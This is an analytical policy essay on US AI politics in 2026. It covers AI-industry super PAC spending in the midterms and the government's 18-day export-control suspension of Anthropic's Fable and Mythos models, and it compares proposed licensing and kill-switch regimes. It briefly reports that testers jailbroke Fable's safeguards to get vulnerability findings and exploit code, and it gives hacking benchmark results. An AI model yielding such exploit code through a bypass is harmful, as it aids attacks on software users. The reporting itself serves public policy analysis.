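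The same fear of China leads some AI companies to ask for more regulation of other companies. Anthropic has publicly supported strict controls on chip exports, including the Diffusion rule, while Nvidia has lobbied against them. Each company's position suits its interests. Nvidia earns money from the chips it sells in China, whereas a developer such as Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and needs the same scarce chips they do.

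Anthropic has not always wanted stricter rules for developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress in 2023 that AI could pose extremely grave threats to national security within two or three years, but that pausing American development would give power to hostile countries. On this view, the government should use chip controls to slow China down and require American developers to disclose their risks without stopping their work.

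David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of frightening people to get rules passed that would hurt start-ups. Large companies sometimes welcome regulation that smaller competitors cannot afford. But SB 53 and the final RAISE Act put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly every start-up.

### The 2026 midterms

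By 2026 AI companies were financing opposite sides in elections. Much of the money went through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and related groups before the midterms.

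The biggest industry network, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and one national law that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run Andreessen Horowitz, gave it 25 million dollars each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another 25 million. The rival Public First network wanted stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave 40 million dollars to the network's non-profit arm. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic had barred the use of its money on elections.

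Much less money was spent on the races themselves. Gage counts 72.3 million dollars, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites another tracker's total of 79 million dollars across 68 seats. In Gage's count, groups that wanted tighter rules spent 44.4 million dollars, about 60 percent more than the industry side's 27.9 million. Olson's theory would not have predicted this, but it assumes that the companies in an industry want the same thing.

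The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future had threatened to attack candidates whose policies would "enable China to gain global AI superiority," according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. It spent about 8 million dollars against Bores, while safety groups spent 19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). Sledge's analysis, which covers only the two main networks, found that Bores accounted for 21.3 million of the 50.7 million dollars they spent on primaries.

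The industry spent 8 million dollars to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety and promised on election night not to take cues from either side. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him. Calvin had an interest in believing that the attacks backfired, and nobody can know how Bores would have done without them.

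After that the industry became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

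Leading the Future spent 4.8 million dollars supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. Graham lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts two more competitive races that the network entered and lost. Its overall record looks better only because it also backed many likely winners. By the summer, 25 of its 28 candidates had won their primaries, according to CNBC. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that such a figure means little, because the cryptocurrency industry's main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

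The safety groups' results are just as hard to interpret. The Democrats backed by Public First won, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Two other groups opposed ten candidates between them, nearly all Republicans, and all ten lost. Gage warns that Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election, so the money may have made little difference.

Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories partly to anxiety about AI and technology. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide most people's votes. The poll does not settle the disagreement, because a Democrat who dislikes data centres would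 probably have voted for a Democrat anyway. The clearest evidence is from local ballot measures, where voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 cases. But those votes were about electricity, water and land, so they are weak evidence of whether voters want safety audits.

Hashim points out that the Democrats have called AI a top priority and, with such large majorities, have less need to compromise. Legislators also have less reason to fear the industry's money. Hashim therefore expects Congress to pass a law stricter than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models, which would go further than the bill Newsom vetoed. Trump would still have to sign it, and the Democrats would first have to agree on it. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) notes that the party won with very different kinds of candidates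 and little consensus on AI. Leading the Future still has just over 20 million dollars and says it will be back in 2028.

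## Security powers turned on AI models in 2026

Congress may give the government power in 2027 to approve the most capable AI models before release. The Trump administration had already exercised a rough version of that power in June 2026, when it used export controls to take Anthropic's newest models off the market for 18 days. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

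### The order and the letters

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement led to an executive order on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would use classified tests to decide which models to cover. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme would miss any major developer that declined to take part.

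Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive work.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to provide either model to another country or to any foreign person, "wherever located." The term "foreign person" covers almost everyone who is not an American citizen or permanent resident, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Miami Herald.

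Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans whom the letter did not restrict. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company would comply but believed the order was a misunderstanding.

The letter did not explain what had gone wrong, and the public accounts from the company, officials and news reports conflict. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

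Administration officials gave a more alarming account. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other testers had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model.

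Anthropic replied that every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including much weaker models of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. The tests do not rule out someone taking the same method further, and that possibility may have worried the government. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation. But S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny a Wall Street Journal story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

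Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. This version, which had fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could vet its few users. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

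On 30 June the department lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also stopped more harmless coding requests. The company also promised the government:

- earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers;
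- quick notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- computing power and staff for joint research;
- help in developing a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Some of these promises extended existing practice, since Anthropic had been giving the government models to test for nearly two years. In his second letter, Lutnick mentioned a further commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not say what it was.

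### Is using a model an export?

Fable runs in data centres, so a user in Toronto who sends it a question over the internet receives an answer but not the model weights. The June letter treated this exchange as an export.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. The first was the department's power to impose interim controls under the 2018 act's section on emerging technologies. The second was BIS's power to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for the second ground, but knew of no precedent for applying it to every foreigner in the world.

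How far the law reaches depends on what exactly the government was controlling. Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates the possibilities in this way:

| What the government controls | Whom this would stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Foreign staff with access to the files | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreigners who ask for them | The letter named whole models, not kinds of answer |
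| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS had long said that remote use of software was not an export |

In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that they were not exporting software if foreigners used it over a network without receiving the code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

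The rule on deemed exports gives the government only limited support. It applies to releases of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user sees neither. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The letter had a firmer basis for foreign engineers at Anthropic who can open the weights than for the company's customers.

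The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to working backwards from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, to something like the source code. Programmers can do this, yet the rule on deemed exports excludes object code. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because distillation is a practical way to improve a competing model, while reconstructing source code is slow and difficult.

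Controlling dangerous answers would avoid the argument about release, since the user clearly receives the answer. Export law covers information needed to develop or use a controlled product, and that information could include cyberattack code. But the letter did not identify which controlled products Fable's answers might help make. The AI Diffusion rule would have put some model weights on the control list, but the administration had abandoned that rule a year earlier.

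A company in Anthropic's position has few ways to get such a letter reviewed. It can apply for a licence or appeal to the head of BIS, who in this case worked for the man who had signed the letter. Because the 2018 act makes BIS hard to sue, a lawsuit has to argue that the government exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. One constitutional argument, that the First Amendment protects software, dates from the encryption cases of the 1990s, and the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

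Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June, before Anthropic did, arguing that the order exceeded what Congress had authorised. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The court therefore never decided whether using a model is an export.

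Future cases could easily end the same way. A lawsuit can take months, and a company loses money every day its product is off the market, so it has good reason to negotiate. The government can also withdraw the letter to end a case it might lose.

### Licensing in practice

The effects reached other companies before the controls on Anthropic ended. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but had limited it at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only.

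The Center is a left-leaning think tank with little sympathy for Trump, but writers on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement an involuntary licensing system and complained that nobody, not even the officials running it, knew how to qualify. R Street, a free-market think tank, described the Fable letter as the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed.

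OpenAI decided to limit its launch two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a competitor. The administration could answer that it never ordered OpenAI to do anything, and that OpenAI called the limited launch a short-term step. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. A company that hears this from the official who runs export controls will probably treat a government request as a requirement.

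Ordinary export licences come with published rules and deadlines, but the administration did not publish its framework for AI models, which it reportedly finished in early August. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

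Officials have a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret, since a published hacking test would help developers train for it and might help attackers. Tech Policy Press suggests classifying the test but publishing a rough measure of computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether to expect a review. Without any public criteria, an administration could favour one company and outsiders would have trouble noticing. The Center for American Progress raises this danger but offers no evidence that it happened with GPT-5.6.

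### The dispute with the Pentagon

Suspicions of favouritism were stronger in Anthropic's case because it was already fighting the Pentagon in court. In that dispute the company wanted to restrict how people used its models, and the government objected.

Anthropic had signed a 200 million dollar contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It relaxed its usual terms for national security work, but still prohibited the use of Claude, its family of models, for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the later dates from the appeals court's opinion:

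| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally finds that Claude presents a significant supply-chain risk |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

The designation also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. According to R Street, the government had never before applied it to an American company. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. A supplier has less power to set conditions when the customer can turn to a competitor.

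The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one supply chain risk designation illegal and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Anthropic had argued that the decision was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the Pentagon's powers. The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, as Huamani reports in *Federal court says US government can label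 Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The Pentagon's concern is real, because a supplier that can change a model remotely could disable something soldiers depend on. But so could almost any company that updates its software after selling it. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA objects that the ruling stretches the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors unsure what might count as one. The Pentagon could also have dealt with Anthropic's limits by not renewing the contract, without restricting other contractors.

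Some people saw the June export letter as a continuation of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth publicly welcomed it and said events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans then to restrict comparable models from other companies. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens this explanation, since OpenAI was on much better terms with the Pentagon. Bad relations may still have made officials quicker to send Anthropic a letter when they might have phoned another company.

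### What the shutdown achieved

The June letter constrained a private firm faster than any of the chip controls did. The government restricted Fable three days after its release. Kessler said the letter had not gone through the interagency review given to ordinary licences, and did not need to. Nvidia's access to the president helped it win licences over many months, whereas Anthropic had no time to lobby before the letter took effect. The case fits Mastanduno's account of a strong executive well.

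The restriction did not last, but the practice of asking the government before a release continued with GPT-5.6. Enforcement was easy because one company, Anthropic, could switch the models off. The letter required blocking only foreign users, which would have been harder to enforce because some of them could have used American accounts or proxies, as Chinese researchers already did to reach American models.

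The shutdown probably denied rivals very little. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, anyone blocked from Fable could have found the same flaws with an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7, which the US government had no way to withdraw. American export rules also generally exempt software its maker has published, and they give BIS little power over a Chinese developer that releases a model from Beijing.

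Closed American models still had a clear lead in hacking. In July the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's new open-weight model, Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, summarise the results. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's browser, K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did so on about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, the results were closer:

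| | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so these figures are more relevant to someone who steals or jailbreaks such a model than to an ordinary user of Fable. A control could therefore deny attackers something valuable if the safeguards failed badly, but its value would shrink as open-weight models improved. K3 is far too big for a home computer. At four bits per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory. An intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group could rent that much memory.

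The shutdown also harmed America's allies. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in friendly countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. Some were using the models to find weaknesses in their own networks. Basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, so losing Fable for 18 days was unlikely to leave a well-run network defenceless. But the shutdown showed allied governments that an American official could cut off a tool they might later depend on.

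Competitors quickly used this in their advertising. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and promised access without borders, and that the Japanese developer Sakana promoted a model as free of export-control risk. The paper treats the releases as responses to the letter, but developers need much longer than a day to build a model, so the letter more likely gave them a good sales argument for products they had already made. It is too early to tell how many customers it won them, since Chinese open-weight models had been gaining users since 2024.

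### Alternatives

Most critics wanted Congress to replace improvised letters with a law, and Anthropic agreed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written shortly before the letter that the government should be able to block a model if outside testers found its risks unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism. War on the Rocks published a more detailed proposal for an expert review body and a separate emergency power. It would require officials to give written findings, keep any restriction proportionate and time-limited, and accept court review. The Center for American Progress would also let Congress override a restriction.

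R Street argues that preclearance is a bad idea even when a government applies it properly, because approval takes time and a large developer can wait longer than a start-up can. An emergency power with a short time limit would partly meet this objection, because most releases would go ahead without permission. But officials would still have to recognise an emergency, and the two sides could not agree on whether Fable's jailbreak was one.

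The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down their models after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). CyberScoop published an objection that the switches could put critical infrastructure at risk. A hospital or power company that relied on a model could lose it without warning, and an attacker who gained control of the switch could cause the shutdown.

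BIS could also publish a rule without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that worry officials and put models with those features in a temporary category on the control list, using the 2012 procedure that IBM's Christopher Padilla recommended in 2018. All developers would face the same rule, but, as with other performance thresholds, a developer could avoid it by training a model to score just below the cutoff. The rule also would not settle whether BIS has any authority over remote use.

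Graylin and Rosenwasser would regulate safety at home instead of trying to keep models from foreigners. They point out that more than 700 generative AI models had completed China's registration process by the end of 2025 without obvious harm to the industry. This shows that a country can review models and still develop good ones, but China's reviews are largely about political content, so they are weaker evidence of how much testing for dangerous abilities would burden developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that heavy rules can protect established companies and slow a fast-moving industry. Domestic rules would also do nothing about a foreign model that anyone can download, and a hostile government could use an American model as soon as the model passed the tests.

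Woodward and Rogoyski propose negotiated guarantees of access for allies. A guarantee could require notice before a shutdown and keep the models available to organisations that defend power grids and hospitals. The June exemption for trusted partners shows that the government can distinguish between users in this way, though Anthropic says the first organisations to regain access to Mythos were American.

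An ally would have reason to doubt a guarantee that the Commerce Secretary could suspend by letter. Without that power, though, the United States might be unable to act if a dangerous model leaked through an ally's network. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want allies to have other protections, such as shared regional computing capacity and open-weight models that they run themselves. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so an ally that used them to reduce its dependence on Washington would rely more on Beijing for the next version.
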